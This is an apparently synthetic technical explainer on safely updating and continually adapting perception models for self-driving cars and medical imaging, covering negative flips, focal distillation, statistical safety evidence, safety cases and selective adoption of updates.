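There is little evidence on long runs with lidar. FIND lost an average of 0.4 points, and MOS lost 1.0, when they adapted to simulated fog, rain and snow in sequence without a reset rather than to each separately. But the three passes through KITTI's roughly 3,800 test point clouds correspond to only about 20 minutes of driving.

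### A robot that learns from the ground it has crossed

A model is less likely to reinforce its own errors when its labels come from something other than its own predictions. An off-road robot can get such labels by driving, because any ground it has crossed was passable. *FLINT* (2026) used this idea on a Clearpath Husky A200, a wheeled robot with a single camera, in forest and on gravel. A frozen network extracts features from the camera image, and a small trained part estimates how easily the robot can cross each area. On the same route and day, with the same planner, the best versions trained on the robot's own experience needed fewer human interventions than one trained on human labels.

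Other robots take labels from their footholds, the sound of their wheels or the shaking of their bodies. *Wild Visual Navigation* (2024) describes a robot that creates its labels and learns from them as it moves. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026), Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues use motion sensors to score the terrain and train a camera model on the scores. What the model learned also transferred to robots that move differently.

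A car can use a clear view of a pedestrian from nearby to correct the label it gave the same person at a distance a few seconds earlier. This only works if the detector recognises the person at some point.

### Safeguards

Limiting which weights can change takes little compute, but it isn't enough to prevent collapse. Tent still collapsed in the long tests, although it can adjust only a small share of the weights. In a layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3×3 filters, it can adjust 512 scales and shifts, while about 590,000 other weights stay fixed.

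A stored copy of the original weights is more useful. It can serve as a frozen teacher, and the software can restore it on a schedule or after a warning. The warning should not rely on confidence, because lowering entropy raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right. A reset also erases what the model has usefully learned, so it has to adapt again. For a car whose six cameras each take twelve pictures a second, RDumb's interval of 64,000 images would mean a reset about every 15 minutes.

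A holding period keeps new weights out of service until they pass a test on labelled data, including rare cases stored for replay. This suits a lasting change, such as a new lidar, but is too slow for fog that lifts within an hour. Teams can prepare for temporary conditions instead. For example, the repair networks of Thai and colleagues do not change in service, so engineers can test the exact version that will run.

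### How can a team test weights that do not exist yet?

Without a holding period, nobody has tested the version in service. A detector that updates after every eight point clouds, and receives ten a second, changes 4,500 times an hour. Each car also sees different streets, so a fleet of 1,000 cars soon runs 1,000 different models. To investigate an accident, engineers would need the weights the car was using at the time. The car therefore has to save its weights regularly, or record enough data to repeat every update in the same order.

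A team can test the updating procedure in advance by running it on many recorded drives and scoring the resulting weights on a fixed labelled test set. The drives have to be as long as the longest run in service, because a method such as ETA can score very well on a short test and collapse on a longer one. Regular resets make such long tests feasible by limiting the length of a run.

Even then, the evidence is statistical. If none of 300 independent, representative test runs ends in a serious loss of accuracy, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With a reset every 15 minutes, 1,000 cars would complete 4,000 runs an hour, and a 1 percent failure rate would mean 40 failures an hour.

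## How can an update be better on average and still fail cases the old model passed?

A team testing an update before release usually starts by comparing its average score with the deployed model's. The average can rise even if the update fails many cases that the deployed model handled, as long as it corrects more mistakes than it adds. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, use the term negative flip for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is a corrected mistake. *RiskBlend* (2026) calls a negative flip a "regression fault", a term from software testing.

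### Counting flips

Suppose a team runs both models on the same 10,000 labelled images, and the number of errors falls from 500 to 400:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old model wrong | 250 | 250 |

The update corrects 250 mistakes and adds 150. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips, here 150/10,000, or 1.5 percent. The error rate falls from 5 to 4 percent. It would fall by the same amount if the update corrected 100 mistakes and added none, or corrected all 500 and added 400, so distinguishing these updates requires comparing the old and new models' results image by image.

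Some papers divide by the number of cases the old model got right. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), which is not about perception, does this to measure how much correct behaviour an update destroys. In the example, this gives 150/9,500, or 1.6 percent, which is close to the 1.5 percent from the first method. But if the old model had got only 2,000 images right, the same 150 losses would still be 1.5 percent by the first method and 7.5 percent by this one, so it helps to check the denominator before comparing two papers.

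Accurate models also have fewer negative flips simply because they make fewer mistakes. If the mistakes of the two models were unrelated, the new one would fail 4 percent of the 9,500 images that the old one got right, or 380. The actual 150 is 39 percent of that number. Yan and colleagues call this ratio the relative negative flip rate:

relative rate = negative flip rate / [(1 − old error rate) × new error rate]

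These definitions suit classifiers, which give one answer per image. A team with a detector has to decide what to count. It could check whether each model found each labelled pedestrian, but it would then need to count new false alarms separately, because they match no labelled object. Strict cut-offs also create unimportant flips. If a correct box must overlap the true one by at least 70 percent, a drop from 71 to 69 percent turns a hit into a miss, although the car would probably behave the same way.

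New mistakes can do more harm than the same number of old ones because people have learned to work around the old ones. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes experiments in which workers could accept the advice of an AI that was initially right 80 percent of the time, or do the task themselves at a cost. Updates that made the AI more accurate but added mistakes where workers weren't used to seeing them lowered the team's performance. A radiologist who knows which kinds of image the software misreads could similarly miss new errors after an update.

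### Why do right answers get lost?

Forgetting is one cause, but negative flips also occur when no training data are missing. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Each correctly classified 78.3 percent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, but their results differed on 10.4 percent of the photographs. If half of those are photographs that only the old copy classified correctly, replacing it with the other copy gives a negative flip rate of 5.2 percent and no change in accuracy.

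The training loss adds up the errors on all images. Many sets of weights give nearly the same total but make their mistakes on different images, and the loss doesn't favour the set that keeps the old model's right answers. Yan and colleagues found that flips were more common on images about which a group of models was uncertain. But uncertainty did not clearly separate the flipped images from the rest, so a team can't find all its flips by checking only the uncertain cases.

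Starting from the old weights reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In another test, Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on half of ImageNet's images from each class, then fine-tuned it on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.58 to 24.92 percent, with a negative flip rate of 3.28 percent. On the 50,000 test images, the fine-tuned model corrected about 3,470 of the old model's mistakes and made about 1,640 new ones. The second training set included every image from the first, so missing old data cannot explain the new mistakes. A model trained from scratch on the full set had a lower error rate, 23.65 percent, but a higher negative flip rate, 3.98 percent.

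Adding new classes can also cause these failures. A classifier's margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose a picture of a cyclist scores 5 for "cyclist" and 3 for "pedestrian", a margin of 2. If the team adds the class "scooter rider" and the picture scores 4.5 for it, the margin shrinks to 0.5, and a slight change in the weights can now change the answer. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a small demonstration where adding dogs to a classifier interfered with its recognition of cats.

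### Training that protects right answers

Yan and colleagues' remedy is called positive-congruent training. Its main version, focal distillation, is a form of distillation with a larger penalty where the old model was right:

*L* = *L*<sub>new</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> · ½‖*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>i,old</sub>‖²

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the new model's list of raw class scores for image *i*, and *z*<sub>i,old</sub> is the old model's. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> is 6 if the old model classified the image correctly and 1 if it did not. Ordinary distillation gives every image the same weight, so it trains the new model to copy the old model's mistakes as strongly as its correct answers.

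The table shows the results of training ResNet-18, a smaller classifier, a second time on the same ImageNet data. The first model had an error rate of 30.24 percent. In the last row, the old and new models are each a group of 16 networks whose scores are averaged, and the old group had an error rate of 26.07 percent.

| Training of the new model | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.29% | 6.44% |
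| Ordinary loss counts double where the old model was right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Groups of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Averaging 16 networks cancels much of the random variation between training runs, but running them takes 16 times as much computing as running one. *ELODI* (2022) describes a way to train a single network to imitate such a group, so only one network has to run.

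Focal distillation also helped in the fine-tuning test, which is closest to an ordinary update. It lowered the negative flip rate from 3.28 to 2.39 percent and left the error rate almost unchanged, at 24.91 percent.

The loss of accuracy was much greater when the team changed both the network's design and the amount of training data. Focal distillation lowered the flip rate from 3.56 to 2.44 percent but raised the error rate from 23.81 to 27.90 percent. Per hundred images, the new model made about one fewer new mistake but corrected about five fewer of the old model's mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes the same trade-off for an earlier penalty on new mistakes, where a heavier penalty produces fewer of them but probably also a less accurate model.

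After a sensor change, focal distillation has the same weakness as ordinary distillation, because it still trains the new model to match the old one's wrong answers, though with a sixth of the weight it gives to right ones. Yan and colleagues tried penalising only departures from right answers, but with a weight of 1 on images the old model got right and 0 on the others, the flip rate fell only to 5.25 percent. They think the new model has to be trained on the old one's behaviour on all images to reproduce any of it reliably.

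Ricci and colleagues address the shrinking margins by adding a fixed bonus *k* to the score of every new class during training, which makes the old classes harder to get right. Suppose a picture of a cyclist scores 3 for "cyclist" and 2 for the new class "scooter rider". With only these two classes, the probability of "cyclist" is 73 percent. A bonus of 1.5 raises the scooter score to 3.5 and lowers that probability to 38 percent. To get back to 73 percent, the network has to raise the cyclist score to 4.5. The bonus no longer applies after training, so the cyclist has a margin of 2.5 instead of 1.

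The bonus alone makes the model worse at the new classes, so the method adds focal distillation from two models, the old one and a separate model trained on all the classes without a bonus. Ricci and colleagues tested the method by training a classifier on half of ImageNet's classes and then a new one on all of them.

| Update | Training | Negative flip rate | Error rate, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
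| ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 | No protection | 9.15% | 32.88% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 | Margin-preserving | 6.09% | 32.76% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | No protection | 6.14% | 26.38% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | ELODI | 4.27% | 24.36% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | Margin-preserving | 3.49% | 25.50% |

The flip rates are for the old classes. In another test, where the team fine-tuned only the last layer of an image transformer, the method reduced the flip rate from 7.08 to 3.26 percent. The method requires training an extra model and choosing *k* for each dataset. The team used 1.5 for ImageNet and 4 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

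Most sensor updates add no classes, so the bonus would never apply, leaving only the distillation. The method is more relevant to a fleet that starts to label scooter riders separately. All these experiments used photographs of single objects, and it is uncertain how well the methods work for detectors, which must also place a box. Another approach is to choose among the changes after training. *RALC* (Yin, 2026) adopts parts of a segmentation update while limiting the added errors on normal images.

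### Resistance to attack can also flip

An updated model can still give the right answer on an ordinary image but be easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) defines a robustness negative flip as an image on which no attack of a given strength fools the old model, but at least one fools the new model. The test runs a separate attack against each model because an alteration designed to fool one may not be the best way to fool the other.

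One study compared seven published classifiers built to resist attacks, using 2,000 small photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Even when the new model was more resistant on average, roughly 2 to 6 percent of the images were robustness flips, meaning that the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. In one update, the share of images on which an attack succeeded fell from 41.55 to 40.65 percent, because 144 images became safe while 126 became vulnerable.

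Positive-congruent training made this problem worse. Over the ten updates with the most robustness flips, it reduced ordinary negative flips by an average of 1.6 percentage points but increased robustness flips by 11 points. It trains only on ordinary images, so its loss does not penalise a model for becoming easier to attack. Angioni and colleagues' own method trains on attacked images and gives extra weight to those the old model withstood. It reduced ordinary flips by 1.0 point and robustness flips by only 0.2 points, so it mostly kept robustness flips from increasing.

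Few attackers could alter every pixel a car's camera records, but fog or glare could have the same effect. A team that reduces flips on clear daytime images may be adding them in conditions missing from its training and test sets.

### Two versions of a mammography AI

The clearest example from a product in clinical use is a Norwegian study of Transpara, a commercial AI that reads screening mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 stored examinations, taken from 47,840 women at two centres between 2009 and 2018. The newer version has a different network design and, according to the company, more varied training data.

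Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer. The data included 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 200 interval cancers, which were found within two years after a screening that had not detected them. For all 937 cancers together, the AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The next table shows which version gave each cancer a 10.

| Score of 10 from | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
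|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 631 | 66 |
| New version only | 58 | 23 |
| Old version only | 11 | 24 |
| Neither version | 37 | 87 |

The update was clearly better on cancers found at screening, giving the top score of 10 to 689 of them, up from 642. Even so, 11 cancers lost their top score, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Among interval cancers, the number scored 10 hardly changed, from 90 to 89, because 24 lost that score and 23 gained it. The 24 losses are 12 percent of all the interval cancers and 27 percent of those that the old version had scored 10.

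Some of the score changes among interval cancers are probably due to chance. A tumour may not have been visible yet when the image was taken, and both radiologists had read 20 of the 24 lost cases as normal. The old version gave a 10 to about a tenth of all examinations, so around 20 of the 200 interval cancers would have received one by chance alone. Larsen and colleagues did not check whether the software had marked the right spot in the cases whose scores changed.

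The effect on patients depends on how a clinic uses the score. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of version 1.7, two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. Under that rule, the update would have given 81 of the Norwegian women with cancer a second reader and taken the second reader away from 35 others. In total, it would have sent 642 more examinations to two readers. Among women whom radiologists had recalled but who did not have cancer, the number with a score of 10 rose from 774 to 963.

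All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, and the results may differ on other machines. Still, a hospital that saw only the higher AUC would not have known that its new software rated 35 cancers as less suspicious than before.

### Four choices that can change the verdict

*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving planners, shows that even a careful team can reach the wrong conclusion if it measures the wrong thing. The planners receive a list of road users and a map, so the benchmark does not test perception, and its figures do not estimate how much performance a detector would lose. However, anyone evaluating a detector faces the same choices about what to measure.

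The team started from two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, and treated each starting version as the deployed one. It then fine-tuned them on seven groups of recorded scenes, one group after another. It used four methods: updating all the weights, training adapters alone, and training adapters with either replay or gradient projection. Each method had three runs, two with different random seeds and one with the groups in reverse order, which makes 12 runs per planner. Any verdict on these runs depends on four choices:

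| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Kind of test | Open loop: compare the planned path with the one the human driver took. Closed loop: let the planner drive a simulated car for 20 seconds. |
| Reference | The deployed planner, the previous version, the version that had just learned each group, or the best version since then |
| Summary | The final version, the average over all seven updates, or the worst of them |
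| Training sequence | The order of the groups and the random seed |

In open-loop tests, the final version of PlanTF planned paths closer to the human ones than the deployed version did in 6 of 12 runs, but it scored lower in closed loop in all 12. With replay, for example, the average distance from the human path shrank from 3.56 to 3.03 metres in the main run, while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454 on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner's mistakes don't affect where the car goes in an open-loop test, whereas in closed loop a small deviation puts the car somewhere the human driver never was, and the planner has to continue from there.

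Li and colleagues also counted the simulated scenes where a planner's result changed between pass and fail. A planner passed a scene if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made enough progress. The deployed Diffusion Planner passed 48 of 56 scenes. After the main run with adapters alone, it failed 28 of those 48 and passed 2 scenes it had failed before. With replay, it failed only 1 of the 48 and again passed 2 it had failed before.

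Losses and gains can be uneven by chance. If an update does neither net harm nor net good, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 2 would occur about once in a million times. PlanTF with replay lost 9 passes and gained 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 42 percent of the time.

The replay result does not show that the update was worth releasing, because on a larger set of 630 scenes, Diffusion Planner with replay scored 0.820 in closed loop, compared with 0.851 for the deployed version.

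The advantage of replay also depended on the order of training. Most of the damage to Diffusion Planner with adapters came from the "stationary" group, which was last in the main run. When the order was reversed, that group came first and later updates repaired most of the damage. The final scores were then 0.776 without replay and 0.786 with it. A company that released every version would still have put the damaged planner on the road before the later updates repaired it.

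Two update methods can rank differently by final score than by average score. In the main run, the final Diffusion Planner scored 0.538 with all its weights updated and 0.318 with only adapters trained. Averaged over the seven updates, however, adapter training scored higher, 0.726 to 0.673, although the statistical evidence for this difference is borderline.

### Damage that backward transfer misses

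After a single update, backward transfer compares the new model with the deployed one. In a series of updates, it instead compares the final version's score on each group with the score just after the model learned that group:

backward transfer = average over groups 1 to 6 of (final score − score just after learning the group)

The seventh group is missing because no update came after it to make the model forget it. Suppose the deployed planner scores 0.60 on scenes with waiting pedestrians. Training on those scenes lowers the score to 0.45, and later updates leave it there. These scenes contribute 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 to backward transfer, although the updated planner drives worse in them than the deployed one.

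Li and colleagues split the total change since deployment into two parts:

total change = average change by the time the model has just learned each group + 6/7 × backward transfer

Over the 12 PlanTF runs, the first part was −0.130 and backward transfer was −0.007, for a total of about −0.135. Nearly all the loss was present as soon as the planner had learned each group. An engineer who looked only at backward transfer would have thought the updates did almost no harm.

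Even when backward transfer is calculated correctly and is near zero, many scenes may have switched between pass and fail. In the scenes used for this score, PlanTF lost 116 passes and gained 117 after learning the groups. Some of these changes are random, since the results of two runs of the same method with different seeds differed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes.

### What to compare

The most useful reference is the deployed model, because the decision is whether to replace it. The team should save its output on every test case and run the candidate on the same cases. Training the candidate again with a different random seed shows how many results change between pass and fail by chance. That number helps in judging the training method, but a new failure endangers a pedestrian just as much when it arises by chance. The team therefore still has to examine the cases that the old model passed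 and the exact version it plans to release fails.

A comparison of the two models should sort negative flips, the cases the old model passed and the new one fails, by class and by danger. Otherwise a gain for buses can outweigh a loss for pedestrians in the average, as happened at TIER IV. Newly missing ten parked cars at 100 metres may be acceptable if the new model detects cyclists better, but newly missing one child at 15 metres may be enough to stop a release. The comparison should also run both models at the confidence cut-offs they would have in service. If it doesn't, a new model that reports more objects will seem to have few negative flips, and its extra false alarms will go uncounted.

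For a car, the case that matters is usually a person on the road, not a single frame. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame but finds them a twelfth of a second later has probably done no harm. A team could count a pass only if the detector finds the person while the car still has room to stop, and keeps tracking them.

Even this is an open-loop test, because the detector's mistakes do not affect the next recorded frame. The final comparison should therefore include the planner. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) does this for driving systems whose perception network passes learned features, not boxes, to the planner. A planner trained on the old features may not work well with the new ones, so the study uses driving performance as its main measure after each perception update. It compares retraining everything after the perception network with inserting a small layer that converts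 the new features for the unchanged planner.

Comparing each candidate only with the version in service can miss a slow decline. If a company accepts a loss of half a point on pedestrians in each of six releases, each loss looks harmless, but together they add up to three points. Running every candidate on a list of the important cases that any earlier release passed would expose the decline.

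## How much testing must be repeated before an update is released?

Running the updated model on old recordings repeats only part of the testing that the deployed model passed before release. That testing may also have included months of driving, staged scenes with dummies and simulated runs with the planner. Full revalidation, which repeats all of it after every update, could take longer than the few months between TIER IV's rounds of retraining. Partial revalidation is faster because it repeats only some of the tests, but it relies on the team knowing which results the update could have changed.

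A team has little reason to skip any recordings that people have already labelled. TIER IV's CenterPoint detector takes about 32 milliseconds per frame, so it could process all 21,000 taxi frames in about eleven minutes. It is harder to decide how much driving to repeat, how many staged scenes to run again and how much new data to label.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of cases. It passes *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

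(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This gives the earlier limit of 1 percent for 300 clean runs, and a limit of 0.1 percent for 3,000. If one of the *n* runs has a miss, the limit is about 4.7/*n*.

The rule counts independent cases, so a thousand frames of one pedestrian crossing one street are closer to one case than to a thousand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation.

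Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so showing that the rate of reported injuries is no higher would take about 4 million miles without one.

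All these figures assume that *p* stays the same throughout. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) accepts such constant-rate models for an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. An update breaks that assumption. Suppose a company has driven 250 million miles without a death, which limits the rate to 1.2 per 100 million miles, and then retrains its detector and drives another 25 million without a death. If only the new miles count, the limit is 12 per 100 million. Counting all 275 million would assume that the vehicle has the same death rate with the retrained detector as with the old one.

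### Both models on the same recordings

Comparing two models requires far fewer test cases if both process the same recordings. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the update corrected 250 mistakes and added 150, so the error rate fell by one percentage point. The standard error of that difference is about √(250 + 150)/10,000, or 0.20 points. With a separate set of 10,000 images for each model, it would be 0.29 points, because one set might be harder than the other. Reducing it to 0.20 points with separate sets would take about 21,500 images per model, or 43,000 in total.

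A paired test saves more images as the models become more alike. If the update corrected 40 mistakes and added 30, separate test sets would need about 134,000 images each to match the paired test.

But pairing does not make rare new failures easier to rule out. If the update newly misses none of 3,000 half-hidden pedestrians, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of such new misses is still about 1 in 1,000. A paired test also cannot show that either model is good enough, because a cyclist whom both models miss counts as no change. And if a team uses the same recordings to choose among candidates for release after release, the winners' scores will come to overstate their performance, so the team should reserve some recordings for the final check.

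A camera change adds another difficulty because old recordings do not show what the new camera would have recorded. A few test cars carrying both cameras solve this by recording the same pedestrian with both at the same moment.

### How much confidence carries over?

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and others at City, University of London have developed conservative Bayesian inference, which lets an assessor give partial weight to test miles driven before an update. The assessor states a few beliefs about the system, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion that fits both those beliefs and the test results.

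*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives an example that doesn't involve a software update. An assessor who is 90 percent sure, before any driving, that a car is a hundred times safer than the average human driver needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. This assumes the worst case, in which the remaining 10 percent of belief is that the car's death rate is just above the human one. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent confidence, so the driving only has to multiply them by about 2.1. Most of the confidence comes from the assessor's initial belief, and the main difficulty is justifying that belief.

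For replacements, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, derive a simple limit. If the old version fails with known probability *p*<sub>A</sub> and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, then before any tests of the new version

expected failure probability of the new version ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*c*

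With *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.001 and *c* = 0.9, the limit is 0.101, about a hundred times the old failure rate. The limit is this high because the assessor has not said how bad the new version might be if it is worse, so the formula allows for it failing every time. A few tests rule that out, and after 100 tests without a failure, the limit falls to about 0.0014.

Littlewood and colleagues show that starting from the old version's record is too optimistic, even when the new version is surely no worse. Suppose the old model's failure rate is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent, and the update would reduce the higher rate to 1 percent and leave the lower rate unchanged. After the new model passes 100 tests without a failure, its expected failure rate is 0.36 percent, but a calculation that starts from the old model's odds gives 0.10 percent. The second figure is too low because 100 clean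 tests practically rule out a rate of 10 percent but not a rate of 1 percent.

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) adds the old version's mileage to the calculation. In one example, the assessor is 90 percent confident that each version causes at most one death per 10 billion miles, and wants to be 95 percent confident that the new one causes at most one per 100 million. With no old version, this would take 75 million miles without a death. The table applies the paper's formula for an assessor who is also 95 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one.

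| Clean miles with the old version | Clean miles the new version still needs |
|---|---|
| None | 81 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Miles driven by the old version strengthen the case for the new one up to a point, then weaken it. Ten billion failure-free miles suggest that the old version is better than its target, and the stated beliefs do not rule out a poor new version when the old one is that good. A real assessor would probably revise the beliefs at that point.

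The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that each version has a constant probability of failure. Its most important input is the 95 percent confidence that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on how often similar changes have made a system worse. To show from its record alone that at most 5 percent of its updates make the system worse, a team would need about 60 consecutive updates without a bad one, which would take 15 years at four updates a year. Repairing a fault or adding a safety monitor gives some reason to expect fewer failures and no new ones. Retraining gives much less reason to expect this, because it usually causes some negative flips.

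Evidence from earlier driving may be of little use after conditions change, even when the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In their example, if there is 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

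### Tracing the effects of a change

Change-impact analysis is the search for everything an update could affect. *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) describes a car in which one network reads traffic signs, another reads road markings, and a third uses both outputs to detect that the car is driving the wrong way. If the team retrains the sign reader to recognise a new sign, it has to test the reader on the new sign and all the old ones, test the wrong-way detector, and check that the retrained network still runs properly on the car's hardware.

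To reduce this work, Madala and Do propose a separate model for each region. If the model for a snowy region causes crashes, the team can retrain and retest only that model, while cars in Arizona keep theirs. However, the team has more models to maintain, and a car has to load a different one when it enters another region.

In ordinary software, an analyst can often show that a change to one function cannot affect another. This is rarely possible in a neural network, because nearly every output depends on nearly every weight. Even a small change to the weights can alter what the network detects. Suppose a detector computes a raw score as a weighted sum of 4,608 inputs, each about 1 in size. If every weight moves by 0.0001 in the direction that lowers the score, the score drops by 0.46. A pedestrian who scored 0.20, or 55 percent confidence, now scores −0.26, or 44 percent. With a cut-off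 of 50 percent, the box disappears and the planner no longer receives a detection that would make it brake.

Large changes to a model's weights can also be harmless. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but leaves every output the same. A team therefore has to measure the updated model's behaviour directly.

### Which parts of the safety case survive?

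A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a widely cited method for building one for a machine-learning component. Under current practice, retraining means going through the whole method again. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose repeating only the parts that the change affects:

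1. During the original development, the team lists the assumptions in the safety case and builds monitors for them. For instance, a moisture sensor can warn that there is more fog than the tests covered.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the team wants to change the model, experts assess which parts of the argument no longer hold. They record their reasons and choose a way of retraining that limits the work of rebuilding it.
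3. The team retrains the model, repeats the affected parts of AMLAS and updates the monitors.

The second step can also end without retraining, for example if the company stops using the cars in fog. The table applies the idea to a detector fine-tuned for a new camera, with the cities and labelling rules unchanged.

| Part of the safety case | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Hazards and the detector's role in the car | Mostly survives |
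| Requirements, such as the distance at which it must find a pedestrian | Survives if the new camera can still meet them |
| Evidence about the data | Survives for old recordings; the team has to add evidence for the new ones |
| Evidence about the training | The team has to rebuild it |
| Test results | The team has to rebuild them, but can reuse the test cases and pass marks |
| Evidence about the detector in the car | The team has to recheck timing, calibration, monitors and the planner's response |

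Picardi and colleagues suggest that old data and frozen parts of the network may need no new assurance work. This is reasonable for the data but doubtful for the frozen parts. A frozen encoder still turns the same image into the same features, but the new camera supplies different images and the retrained layers use the features differently. Picardi and colleagues include no experiments and say they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns in stages.

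### Adopting an update only where it seems safe

RALC, the method by Yin mentioned earlier, limits the harm by using only part of an update's output. Both the old and the new segmentation model run on each image, and the software decides where to accept the new labels:

1. It finds the pixels on which the models disagree.
2. For each of them, it subtracts the old model's confidence in its label from the new model's confidence in its own.
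3. It forms a series of smaller and smaller sets of changes, from all disagreements to none, dropping those with the lowest differences first. A score for the whole image shifts the cut-off.
4. It adopts the largest set that passes a check against an error budget.

The check uses *n* labelled images of normal conditions, called calibration images. An image's loss is the number of errors the changes add minus the number they correct, or zero if they correct more. A set passes if

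*S* + *B* ≤ (*n* + 1)α

where α is the budget in pixels per image, *S* is the total loss on the calibration images at this level of strictness (counting each image's highest loss at this or any stricter level), and *B* is the number of pixels the set would change in the current image. The true labels of that image are unknown, so the rule assumes the worst, that every changed pixel becomes a new error.

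In the main tests, α was about 9,694 pixels, or 1 percent of an image. With ten calibration images, *S* + *B* can be at most 11 × 9,694, or about 106,600. If the models disagree on 120,000 pixels, adopting all the changes fails the check even if *S* is zero. A set of 60,000 changes with an *S* of 20,000 passes.

The expected loss on the next normal image is at most α if that image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. A new city or a new camera breaks this condition. The team also has to finalize both models and the selection rule before it draws the calibration images.

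Yin fine-tuned three segmentation models for bad weather and darkness, mixed their weights with the original ones, and tested them on 500 images taken at night or in rain, snow or fog. The table gives the gains in mIoU points with ten calibration images. The whole-image rule accepts either all the changes in an image or none.

| Model | Full update | Whole-image rule | RALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | 8.9 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
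| SegFormer-B0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Mask2Former | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

On normal daytime images, RALC used 15 to 28 percent of its error budget, more than the whole-image rule did. When Yin compared the two at equal loss on normal images, RALC's lead shrank to 1.1 to 2.4 points.

With 250 calibration images, both rules adopted all three updates in full, so RALC no longer had an advantage. The full updates had always been within the budget, but ten images were too few to show it. At the hour and a half per image that Cordts and colleagues reported, labelling another 240 would take 360 hours. That may be a better choice than using RALC, which took 2.3 to 3.7 times as long per image as the new model alone. RALC was still useful when the budget was halved, because the full update of SegFormer-B0 then exceeded the limit, while RALC kept 5.3 points of gain.

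The guarantee covers average pixel errors, so it can easily allow a rare, dangerous error. Through a 70-degree lens, a pedestrian 40 metres away covers roughly 540 pixels of a test image, so the error budget for one image could erase about 18 such pedestrians. Corrected road pixels can also cancel out lost pedestrian pixels. On one normal image, RALC added 42,324 net errors, more than four times the budget. SegFormer-B2's score for riders on normal images fell from 35.5 to 21.3, although only 16 of those images contained a rider. A team that used RALC would still have to test people and riders separately.

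### A test plan for one new camera

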